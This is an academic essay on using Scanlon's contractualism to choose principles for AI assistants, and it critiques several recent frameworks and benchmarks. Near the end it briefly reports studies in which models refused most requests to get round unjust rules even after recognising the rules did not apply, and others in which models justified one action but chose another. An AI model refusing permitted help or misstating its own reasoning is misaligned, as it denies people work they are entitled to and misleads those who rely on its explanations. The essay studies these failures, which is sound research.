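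Gabriel asks how we could fairly choose principles for machines, because he does not think we should look for the true moral theory and program it into them. Every theory we know of has implications that are hard to believe or leaves a great deal open. Even if we found the true one, we could not expect to convince everybody by evidence and argument, because reasonable people hold very different beliefs about value. Building it into a powerful technology would then mean imposing it on those who remained unconvinced.

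He discusses three ways to choose principles for a machine. We could look for principles that people with different outlooks already accept, each for their own reasons, such as human rights. But people agree more about protection from violence than about a right to health care, and neither determines how long an assistant may hold an appointment. We could use Rawls's veil of ignorance and ask which rules people would choose for assistants if they did not know whether they were Ruth or Daniel. Or we could combine people's actual opinions, by voting or discussion.

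Gabriel has since developed this view. In a 2022 essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he argued that where norms of justice apply to AI systems, the systems must meet a standard of public justification, and their effects on the worst-off need particular attention. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), he and Geoff Keeling argue that machines should follow the principles that result from fair processes for dealing with people's claims. They also reject two popular answers, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Both give too little guidance when a machine's work affects several parties. It is unclear, for example, whether holding ten appointments for an afternoon, as Ruth's assistant did, counts as harmless. Gabriel and Keeling also think that the usual justification for both answers is of the wrong kind.

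None of this commits Gabriel to Scanlon's test, since he is looking for principles that people widely regard as fair.

### Adding up what everyone wants

An obvious way to take account of Daniel is to count his preferences along with Ruth's. Gabriel notes that this suits a common method of building AI, in which developers train an agent to maximise a numerical reward. "Maximise happiness" is easier to turn into such a reward than "respect people's rights".

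Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain the theoretical argument for adding preferences up, which comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person's preferences, and the machine's, obey the axioms of expected utility theory, so that a number can represent how much each of them prefers a given outcome. Suppose also that people share the same beliefs, and that the machine prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Harsanyi proved that the machine's utility for an outcome x must then be a weighted sum of everyone else's:

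U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

He argued separately that the weights should be equal, because someone who did not know which person they would be should assume an equal chance of being anyone.

Suppose the extra choice is worth 1 to Ruth and waiting a week for treatment is worth −100 to Daniel. If the assistant books all ten appointments, the sum is −99, so it should book only one. So far, adding up preferences gives a better result than obedience, since an obedient assistant would have booked all ten.

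Now suppose that 1,000 people in a city have assistants that hold every free appointment at a clinic for a few hours. They do this at different times and at different clinics, so they seldom interfere with each other. Another fifty patients, most of them elderly, still book by phone. Over a year, each of the thousand users gains 1 from having more choice. Five of the fifty cannot see a doctor when they urgently need one, and each loses 100. The assistants cannot predict when this will happen. The gains total 1,000 and the losses 500, so a rule that maximises the sum would let the assistants continue. If everyone voted in their own interest, the users would win by 1,000 votes to 50.

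One of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objections to adding up preferences is that developers often add up the wrong thing. Most people may say they would enjoy a program that can write copyrighted short stories, but their answer doesn't show whether they think such a program should exist. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, people compare a model's answers and judge which is more helpful or less harmful. These judgements measure how good an answer is of its kind, not how well anyone's life is going. If most of the people judging fail to notice an insult to a minority, the model won't learn to recognise it either.

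Another objection is that comparing one person's gains with another's requires a moral justification, which utility theory does not provide. I assumed the figures of 1 and 100 rather than measuring them. Contractualists have a milder version of the same problem.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that working out what would satisfy everyone's preferences is far too complex for one system, much as economists have argued that central planning is. They also think no company has an incentive to build a machine that serves everyone impartially, and that a company that tried would acquire an alarming amount of power. These are good reasons against building such a machine, but a utilitarian could accept them and say that machines should follow simpler rules as long as those rules produce more happiness. The more serious problem is that, in the city with a thousand assistants, the simple rule that produces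 more happiness still leaves five sick people without a doctor.

### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should follow norms that suit its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate these norms. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. On their account, it should not be too sure that it knows what its user wants. When her options are hard to compare, it should help her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It should let her values change without manipulating her, and respect other people, if necessary by refusing to harm them. Such an assistant might ask Ruth which days are likely, book one of them, and offer to change the appointment if a better one is still free in the evening.

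This ideal already protects Daniel to some extent, but a user who pays for an assistant may have a different idea of what makes a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI systems should follow standards that we can justify to each person with a stake in them, on grounds that none can reasonably reject. We can apply Scanlon's test to a principle that lets assistants hold every free appointment while their users decide. Anyone who falls ill could object that this may keep them from a doctor when they urgently need one. Users could object to a stricter principle only because they may get Tuesday when they wanted Thursday. The first objection is far stronger than the second, at 100 to 1, so the patients who phone can reject the permissive principle.

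The result is the same if we judge by people's prospects beforehand. Each of the fifty has a one in ten chance of losing 100, which is an expected loss of 10, and no user gains more than 1. The thousand users' reasons could add up only if they were relevant. A wider choice of times seems no more relevant to whether a sick man can see a doctor than a football match was to whether Jones stayed in agony. The case is harder if the people who phone also have sore shoulders and would wait only a little longer. The users' convenience might then be relevant, and a thousand users might outweigh a few callers.

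Ruth also has a reason of her own to dislike the permissive principle. If everyone had such an assistant, the first person to wake up on Monday would take all ten appointments and the rest would have nothing to choose from. Like White, who wanted an organ he could not have kept, Ruth wants something she would usually lose if everyone were permitted to do the same.

Some philosophers would treat unequal claims differently. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's 2020 paper, defends introducing some randomness into decisions by algorithms. It draws on John Broome's view that fairness requires us to respect claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both ask for the last appointment. On our figures, a proportional lottery would give Ruth about one chance in a hundred. A contractualist would probably give the appointment to Daniel, who could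 object to risking his treatment to give her a tiny chance of a convenient time. Randomness is more attractive when two people are almost equally ill.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "contractualist" broadly, to include Gauthier's contractarianism as well as the views of Rawls and Scanlon. The practical advantages they emphasise are mostly contractarian, such as letting self-interested companies and users gain from cooperation. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, likewise assume the aim is mutual benefit, though they mention reasonable rejection as an alternative. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest a modified version centred on impartial deliberation.

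This difference matters to Daniel. If Ruth's assistant can already take all ten appointments, she gains nothing by agreeing to a rule against it, since the rule makes her slightly worse off and Daniel has nothing to offer her in return. A contractarian can answer that people must start from a fair position, but must then explain why it is unfair for Ruth to start with all ten. On Scanlon's view, her ability to take them gives her no reason to reject the rule.

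Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that Scanlon's contractualism could justify giving copyright holders a veto over programs that copy their work, even if most people want such programs. But on Scanlon's test, a novelist who refused to let a machine quote one sentence to a student would need a sufficient reason, and her ownership of the sentence would not be enough. A legal veto might still be a good way to protect writers' income.

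*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* is mainly about what AI systems should do. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that we also have to change the institutions around them, because a system that perfectly serves its operator can still harm everyone else. The company that sells Ruth's assistant may advertise that its users get the best appointments, and a rival whose assistants left some of those appointments for other patients would lose customers. Like the manager of the factory on the river, the rival should do more than quietly restrain its own assistants. It could, for instance, ask clinics to limit everyone to one booking.

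### Agreeing to a rule and being able to justify it

Developers increasingly train their models to follow a written set of principles, often called a constitution. Asking the public what the constitution should contain seems natural. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which about a thousand people suggested principles on an online deliberation platform. The researchers reduced the suggestions to 75, and about half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the company's own. A model trained on it did equally well on tests of ability and showed less bias.

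Edelman and colleagues describe another method, which uses a language model to interview people about hard cases, such as how a chatbot should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants say what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Someone who began by quoting the Bible might end by saying that the girl should be able to consult people with more experience of life. Participants then judge which of the resulting values would be wiser to follow in a given situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value was not chosen.

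These results are impressive, but they show what people accept, and people may accept a principle that someone could reasonably reject. The thousand users might all approve of holding appointments. Daniel might approve too, because he has waited for doctors all his life and assumes clinics work this way. His low expectations do not make the rule justifiable to him. Likewise, the stricter rule may be justifiable even if a user refuses to give up her advantage.

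Actual agreement can still matter to a contractualist in two ways. First, it can be evidence. People who phone clinics know what it is like to be turned away, and a programmer may never have thought about them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly note that the people most affected by a harm tend to know more about it. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) considers the related argument that large groups are better than individuals at finding out what is right, but notes a possible tension, because people often favour democratic methods when they are uncertain whether there are facts about what is right. This is less of a problem for contractualists if they consult people about how a rule affects their lives and do not treat the majority's moral opinion as an authority.

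Second, agreement can settle which of several reasonable rules to use. An assistant might hold two appointments for an hour or one for a whole day, and perhaps nobody could reasonably reject either rule. If the patients and the clinic adopt one, they create a practice that it would be wrong to violate. Gabriel makes the related point that a principle may be justified before anyone votes on it, but a vote can also make it legitimate, and so binding in a new way.

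The companies' own documents may have a different aim. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, calls itself "a detailed description of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior". A company can have intentions that no one else agrees to, so this description doesn't claim public agreement or justifiability to each person. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it now explains its reasons to the model instead of listing separate principles, as it did before, because a model needs to understand these reasons to use good judgement in new situations. Publishing the reasons also lets other people assess them, but a reason that makes sense to a model or to the company may still not be one the company could offer to Daniel.

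### Who decides what is reasonable?

People disagree about which objections are good enough. Ruth might say that she got there first and that Daniel should buy an assistant if he wants one. A contractualist can set aside some of these opinions because they do not describe a burden on anyone's life, but people who hold them may feel that the company has taken sides. The company has taken sides by Gaus's standard, which starts from each person's own values, so Gabriel's worry about imposing a moral theory applies to contractualism as well.

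Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can agree on particular norms more easily than on how good every possible outcome would be. When a system hardly affects outsiders, its users don't need to agree with anyone else. Ruth's assistant can plan her week around her religion even if her neighbour's assistant doesn't do the same. But this doesn't settle the cases where a machine does affect others, and those cases are why we were looking for principles.

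In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that when people reasonably disagree, crowdsourcing, human feedback and constitutions neither give us enough reason to think a controversial answer is right nor make it politically legitimate. A chatbot could respond to the girl who is considering an abortion by laying out the considerations and leaving the decision to her. Many people on both sides could accept that. But someone who thinks abortion kills a child would say that this response ignores the child's objection, and we cannot use the contractualist test to answer him until we have decided whose objections count.

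Whoever writes a machine's principles will usually decide whose values it follows. *Living constitutions* (2026), which proposes that communities revise an AI constitution over time, asks who should write the first version and where its legitimacy would come from. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, notes that Anthropic's 2023 constitution drew on both the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Gabriel cites a 2019 survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, which found that private companies had produced the largest share and that Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were underrepresented.

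Contractualism explains why it is a mistake for a company to leave people out, though it does not prevent the company from doing so. If the company consults only its users, Daniel's objection is as strong as before, and we can criticise the rule by pointing to him. A company that promised only to follow the majority would have done nothing wrong by its own standard. But a standard for criticism does not give Daniel any power, so he also needs a regulator, a court or at least a clinic manager who can make the company listen.

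### A theory of what people owe each other, applied to a tool

Contractualism can apply even to a machine that owes nobody anything, because people have to answer for their tools, as they do for their guard dogs. If Ruth had asked her brother to make ten bookings under ten names, Daniel could have complained about both of them. When she uses an assistant, he can complain about her if she knew what it would do, and about the company for making an assistant that does it.

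The company's position also resembles the one we imagine in Scanlon's test, because thousands of assistants may actually follow a rule it writes. So the company cannot excuse itself by saying that one user's extra bookings make little difference.

However, a rule that is right for Ruth may not be right for her assistant. Her brother might break a one-booking rule if she were in severe pain and he could see that the waiting room was empty. The company may have good reason to forbid its assistants from doing the same if they often misjudge such cases, since other patients need to rely on them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accommodate this difference because they tie norms to a system's role and uses. Contractualists can too if they assess principles for assistants separately from principles for people.

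Most of an assistant's decisions raise no question of this kind. Nobody else has much of an objection to whether it suggests a physiotherapist, how blunt it is about Ruth's posture, or whether it reminds her about exercises she would prefer to forget. Narrow morality explains why it should not deceive her or take over decisions that are hers to make, but not what good advice would be. The ideal of a good assistant is more useful for that. Edelman and colleagues describe a user who says she wants to live healthily. Before planning anything, the assistant could ask whether she cares about enjoying physical activity or about improving her test results.

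Some of these choices also affect things that narrow morality does not cover. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* proposes a procedure for chatbots and robots that admits only personal reasons. Suppose the clinic asks an assistant to find space for a car park, and the cheapest site is an unvisited marsh where a rare orchid grows. If no one's life would go worse without the orchid, the procedure gives the assistant no reason to mention it. The assistant's developers would need to add a principle about such things and defend it on other grounds.

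## Can a machine carry out the test of reasonable rejection?

Before the company writes a booking rule for Ruth's assistant, it has to decide how many appointments the assistant may hold and for how long. If the limits can be one to ten appointments and one to twenty-four hours, there are 240 possible rules. The company might also make exceptions, such as for patients in severe pain or for clinics that are half empty. Each optional exception doubles the number of possible rules, so ten exceptions bring the total to almost 250,000.

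For each rule, the company would have to imagine people generally accepting it and work out what position everyone would end up in, including callers, receptionists and people whose assistants are slower than Ruth's. Computers are good at searching through possibilities like these. A chess program can examine millions of positions because it has a way of scoring each one, but contractualism doesn't provide a score, so someone has to judge whether Daniel's reason for wanting prompt treatment is sufficient for rejecting a rule, given Ruth's reason for wanting a choice of days. Scanlon denies that we could do this by measuring the two reasons separately and comparing the results, so more computing power doesn't help with that judgment.

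Two recent proposals replace the judgement with something a machine can calculate. One uses the outcome of an imaginary bargain, and the other uses numbers that represent how much each person cares.

### Approximating a bargain

Levine and colleagues start from the agreement that rational people would reach if they had perfect information and unlimited time to negotiate. They suggest making this exact with a solution to bargaining problems that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. For each possible arrangement x, we work out how much each of the N people affected would gain compared with what would happen if they did not cooperate. We then multiply the gains:

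Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

The ideal arrangement is the one with the largest product of people's gains. Multiplying the gains favours arrangements that benefit people evenly. If two people gain 5 each, the product is 25, but if one gains 9 and the other gains 1, the total is still 10 and the product is only 9.

An assistant could not work this out every time it made a booking. Levine and colleagues therefore propose resource-rational contractualism. Under this approach, a system uses shortcuts to approximate the ideal agreement, and it chooses which shortcut to use by balancing accuracy against effort. They borrow the idea from a cognitive science theory of how people make moral decisions. The shortcuts differ in how the system finds out what people would agree to, and in whether the agreement covers a single case or many.

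| What the agreement is about | People negotiate | The system simulates a negotiation | The system reuses an earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single case | The people affected discuss it | Virtual bargaining | Precedents |
| How much each person's welfare should count | A public health body decides how to share out resources | Inferring how much weight a decision would seem to give each person | Stored weights |
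| A general rule | A legislature debates it | Universalisation | Stored rules |

Virtual bargaining means imagining what the people affected by a case would say and agree on if they could discuss it. Universalisation means imagining what would happen if everyone followed a rule. Ruth's assistant could apply a stored rule of one booking per patient almost instantly and keep virtual bargaining for unusual cases.

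A system that knows why people agreed to a rule can also recognise exceptions. Levine and colleagues imagine a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. If everyone within earshot of a New Year's Eve party has agreed to it, enforcing the ban would be pointless, but a police officer may have no way of knowing this. An AI system could ask all the neighbours. Scanlon would probably allow the party too, because nobody in the neighbours' position would have much reason to reject an exception for noise they had agreed to.

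To choose between short cuts, the system looks for the method m with the highest value of

E[Δu₁(xₘ) × … × Δu_N(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)]

Here xₘ is the arrangement the method produces, and C measures the resources the method uses, including those for computing, storing rules and asking people what they want. E is the expected value, used because the system is unsure what other people want. Suppose C is 1 for applying a stored rule and 5 for simulating a bargain. In an ordinary case, the rule might produce a benefit of 10 and the bargain 12, so after subtracting C the rule is better by 9 to 7. In an unusual case, the rule might produce only 2 and the bargain still 12, so the bargain is better by 7 to 1.

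The subtraction brings back the problem of a common unit. If we measured everyone's gains in units half as large, each number would double, and with three people the product would become eight times as large. This wouldn't affect comparisons between products. But the amount subtracted for computing would stay the same, so the system might now choose a method that needs a lot of computation where it had previously chosen one that needs little.

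### Testing the short cuts

Levine and colleagues tested part of this proposal on four language models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini. They developed their prompts with 130 short stories about Hank, a man whose neighbour is away. In one, a stranger offers Hank a million dollars to replace a flower in the neighbour's garden with a plastic one. In another, the stranger offers him ten cents to pour concrete down the neighbour's drains.

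Levine and colleagues then used 240 stories about AI agents, written with help from Gemini. In the 120 easy stories, breaking a rule would do serious harm for a small benefit to one party. In the 120 hard stories, breaking it would do little harm and benefit everyone involved. They counted it as correct to keep the rule in every easy story and to break it in every hard one.

Each model received four prompts. One asked only for a yes or no, one told the model to apply simple rules, and one told it to simulate a bargain. The fourth told it to choose between rules and bargaining according to how unusual the case was and how much was at stake.

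All the models did almost perfectly on the easy stories. Applying rules took little computing but gave poor results on the hard stories. Simulated bargaining was nearly perfect on both sets and produced the longest answers. When the models chose their own method, they tended to use rules for the easy stories and bargaining more often for the hard ones, so their accuracy and the amount of computing they used fell between those of rules and bargaining. The choice of method helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most.

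In one hard story, an assistant needs an old work email to save a project, but the email is in the private archive of Chloe, a colleague who is travelling and cannot be reached. If the project succeeds, the team will share a $1.2 million bonus and Chloe will keep her job for at least two years. DeepSeek R1 rejected opening the archive when it applied rules, because the archive was private, but approved it when it simulated a bargain, on the grounds that Chloe would have agreed.

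This is a reasonable answer, but the experiment gives little reason to think that the models can apply Scanlon's test. Levine and colleagues defined the correct answer as the one that benefits everyone, and the bargaining prompt told the models to look for that. A high score therefore shows mainly that the models could follow the prompt. A utilitarian who added up the gains and losses would also have got nearly all the stories right, since the benefits are large and the harms small whenever the correct answer is to break the rule.

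The bargaining prompt also told the models to ignore their earlier assumptions about rights and to assume that their decision would not set a precedent. Scanlon would consider what it would be like to work in an office where assistants could open your private archive whenever they calculated that you would benefit. Chloe might still accept a narrow exception for work emails in an emergency. But the prompt excludes her interest in counting on her archive staying private, which is a large part of the grounds on which she could object.

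### Turning objections into arguments

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (August 2026) follows Scanlon more closely. It presents a proposal with no experiment, but works through an example in detail. A home assistant knows that a man, whom we'll call Amir, has secretly smoked a cigarette. His partner, Bea, is now talking to the assistant, which has to decide whether to tell her.

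The assistant scores how strongly the information affects two values, privacy and autonomy, for each person. Amir scores 3 for privacy and 2 for autonomy, and Bea scores 1 and 2. A reason must score at least 2 to count, so Bea's privacy does not count.

The assistant then adds facts that nobody disputes. The information is about Amir, Bea would receive it, and Amir has not agreed to share it. Four rules connect these facts to a decision:

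1. If information is about you and someone else would receive it, you have a privacy concern.
2. If you have a privacy concern and the information is sensitive enough for you, the assistant should not disclose it.
3. If the information is about you and you have agreed to share it, rule 2 does not apply to you.
4. If you would receive the information and it matters enough to your autonomy, the assistant should disclose it.

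Rules 1 and 2 give Amir an argument of weight 3 against disclosure. Rule 4 gives Bea an argument of weight 2 for disclosure, because knowing about the cigarette would help her make better-informed choices. Amir's autonomy score was also high enough to count, but it produces no argument because he would not be receiving any information. The two arguments conflict, so the assistant compares their weights. Amir's outweighs Bea's, so the assistant keeps his secret.

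One argument can attack another by contradicting its conclusion, as here, or one of its premises. Both kinds of attack succeed unless the attacking argument is weaker. An argument can also show that a rule the other argument relies on does not apply, which defeats that argument regardless of their relative weight. If Amir had agreed to share the information, rule 3 would have removed his objection and the assistant would have told Bea.

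The framework represents each of Scanlon's conditions on objections. Objections must be personal, so the rules allow Amir to complain about losing his own privacy but not about someone else losing theirs. They must be generic, so the rules apply to anyone in the same position and refer to broad values instead of particular tastes. They must also belong to individuals, so each argument normally contains only one person's reason, and many weak arguments cannot outweigh a strong one.

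The paper calls this comparison a form of virtual bargaining, but Levine and colleagues use the term differently. The assistant compares Amir's and Bea's objections once and gives a verdict. Amir and Bea do not make offers or look for a deal that benefits them both. The paper suggests letting people challenge each other's arguments and revise their own over several rounds, which would be more like a real discussion.

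The main difficulty is where the numbers come from. The paper acknowledges that it connects an argument's weight to reasonable rejection only informally, and that people could manipulate the result. For example, if Bea claimed to rate the importance of autonomy at 4, the assistant would tell her about the cigarette.

Even honest numbers could misrepresent the strength of an objection. On Scanlon's test, neither strong feelings nor low expectations change that strength. But Daniel, who is used to waiting for doctors, might give his own treatment a 1, and the assistant would then discard his objection before comparing it with anyone else's. The paper's defence of this filter is that people cannot reasonably reject a principle on grounds outside their own values, which is closer to Gaus's view than to Scanlon's. In practice, the system's designers might set the numbers instead. This would stop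 Bea from exaggerating, but the designers would then make the judgement that we wanted the machine to make.

The framework also evaluates one disclosure at a time, whereas Scanlon evaluates principles. It takes no account of what living with such an assistant would be like, or of whether a better rule might let the assistant suggest that Bea ask Amir herself. Because it doesn't count how many people have an objection, it also cannot show that the lifeguard should save five swimmers instead of one. Each of the five has an argument as strong as the lone swimmer's, so the arguments defeat each other and the system reaches no verdict. Scanlon has always wanted to say that the lifeguard should save the five, but the framework has no counterpart to either his tie-breaking argument of 1998 or his revised argument of 2025.

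### How people and language models reason

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested whether people prefer compromises with a larger Nash product to those with a larger sum. It asked American adults, 102 in each of four conditions, to choose the best compromise between three groups of equal size. In one scenario, a health department could either save people in one group $1 per medical visit and people in the other two $101, or save everyone $51. The first proposal has the larger sum (203 to 153), and the second has the larger product (132,651 to 10,201).

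When the two methods disagreed, people clearly preferred the larger product. Without charts, they chose it in 116 of 216 responses and the larger sum in 37. With charts, they chose the product in 145 to 165 of 216 responses. GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly. But in the main set of scenarios, when both methods recommended the same proposal, GPT-4 did no better than chance in three of the four conditions.

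These results suggest that people care about more than the total, but they don't show that people apply Scanlon's test. Someone in the group that saves $1 would be $50 better off under the equal proposal, and someone in either of the other groups would be $50 worse off. Their objections are therefore equally strong, unless an objection counts for more when it comes from someone who has less. The participants may have believed that it does, or they may have just liked equal shares.

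Other researchers have asked language models to use Scanlon's theory directly. *MoReBench* (2025) includes 30 scenarios on contractualism and 30 on each of four other theories. Experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for a good answer to each scenario, and a language model checked the tested models' reasoning against them. Scores on contractualism ranged from 41.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72 per cent for Qwen3-235B. The models averaged about 65 per cent on both utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. The tested models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

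A good score is hard to interpret, partly because longer reasoning tends to meet more of the criteria. When experts wrote high-quality answers to 30 of the benchmark's general scenarios, two groups of answers averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) investigates whether this kind of scoring is sensitive enough to abilities that models already have, by comparing the experts' criteria for 100 scenarios with criteria that models wrote for the same scenarios.

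When models choose their own approach, they seldom keep to one moral theory. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, asked three models to reason about moral questions in four steps. Another model judged which theory each step relied on most, and the theory changed between consecutive steps more than half the time. Only about one answer in six relied mainly on the same theory throughout. In another experiment with six models, accuracy fell from 60.8 to 53.4 per cent when the models had to keep to one theory. This is weak evidence against contractualism, because the second figure is an average over five theories and the correct answers came from existing collections of everyday moral judgements.

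A model can also sound like a contractualist without acting like one. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) finds that nearly all of the 13 models it examined used the language of mature moral reasoning, whatever their size or design. Some justified one course of action and chose another. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that the models may have learned how good moral reasoning sounds without learning how to do it.

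*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, 2026) reports a similar result for 18 model configurations that were asked to help people get round unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the requests. They discussed why the rule should not apply in 57.5 per cent of cases, but this generally did not lead them to help. This is a problem for the short cuts that Levine and colleagues propose. A stored rule saves effort safely only if the system stops following it when the reasons for it no longer apply, and these models often recognised reasons not to apply a rule without acting on them.

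### Bargains, predictions and judgements

Suppose two neighbours share a well that gives 100 litres of water a day. If they cannot agree, one of them can use her pump to take 60 litres, and the other will get nothing. Let x be the litres the woman with the pump receives under an agreement. She gains x − 60 and her neighbour gains 100 − x, so the Nash product is (x − 60)(100 − x), which is largest when x is 80. If neither had a pump and both would get nothing without an agreement, they would receive 50 litres each.

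The woman with the pump gets 30 litres more because she can do without an agreement more easily than her neighbour, not because she is thirstier. On Scanlon's view, that advantage gives her no reason to reject an equal division. Her neighbour could object to an 80–20 split because he needs the water, and she would have to answer with a need of her own. Similarly, if Ruth's bookings are limited, the product of her loss and Daniel's gain is −100, so the bargain leaves things as they are.

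Instead of bargaining, a language model could predict what people would accept, and it might do this very well because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. But in the town where everyone accepts that masters may beat slow apprentices, an accurate prediction would be that the apprentices accept it too. To apply Scanlon's test, the model has to judge whether the apprentices have sufficient reason to reject the practice, a question they may never have considered.

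Levine and colleagues note that much of their account would still hold if the system aimed for principles nobody could reasonably reject rather than for mutual benefit. The system would then look for the principle whose strongest individual objection was weakest, with some adjustment for numbers, and it could still store the results as rules. This would remove the advantage of owning a pump, but the system would still need a way to determine how strong each objection was.

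The argumentation framework is closest to Scanlon, because it compares people's objections and ignores their bargaining power. But it doesn't cover what would happen if everyone followed a rule, which universalisation does. A better system might combine the two. Levine and colleagues suggest that several AI systems could each represent one of the people affected, and that a human committee could accept or reject the result. This would be quite close to Scanlon's test if the systems argued about general principles and the committee judged whether each objection was sufficient, rather than who had struck the best deal. People would still make the most difficult judgement, but they would be less likely to overlook a position or a better alternative.

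### What would show that a system applies the test well?

A useful experiment would include cases where contractualism disagrees with other methods. In the city with a thousand assistants, adding up gains favours the users, while contractualism favours the five patients who cannot see a doctor. At the well, bargaining gives one answer and reasonable rejection another. If a system gives the contractualist answer in such cases, we can rule out that it is only adding up gains or working out a bargain.

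We should also change one detail of the case at a time. If Ruth's assistant is faster, or Daniel is more timid, the verdict should stay the same, because neither change affects the strength of his objection. If Daniel has a sore shoulder instead of an infection, or another clinic opens next door, the verdict may have to change. The system should also give the right answer when it is making bookings, not only when someone asks it for a verdict.

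The wording of the question matters too. *OMIT the Action* (2026) tells a model to reason as a follower of Scanlon and choose the option "whose grounds are least reasonably rejectable overall". This prompt is about actions, not principles, so a model could answer it perfectly and still miss the effects of people generally accepting a principle. A better prompt would have the model list several principles that permit the action and say, for each principle, who would be in what position and what they could say against it. We could then check whether the model had found the objections that matter and whether removing one of them changed its verdict.

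Finally, we need answers to compare with the system's. Philosophers who know the theory could judge the cases separately, without seeing the system's answers. When they agree, its answers should usually match theirs. If they remain divided, as they might over how much of her salary the office worker must give away, the system should report that the answer is uncertain, and an exact figure would count against it.
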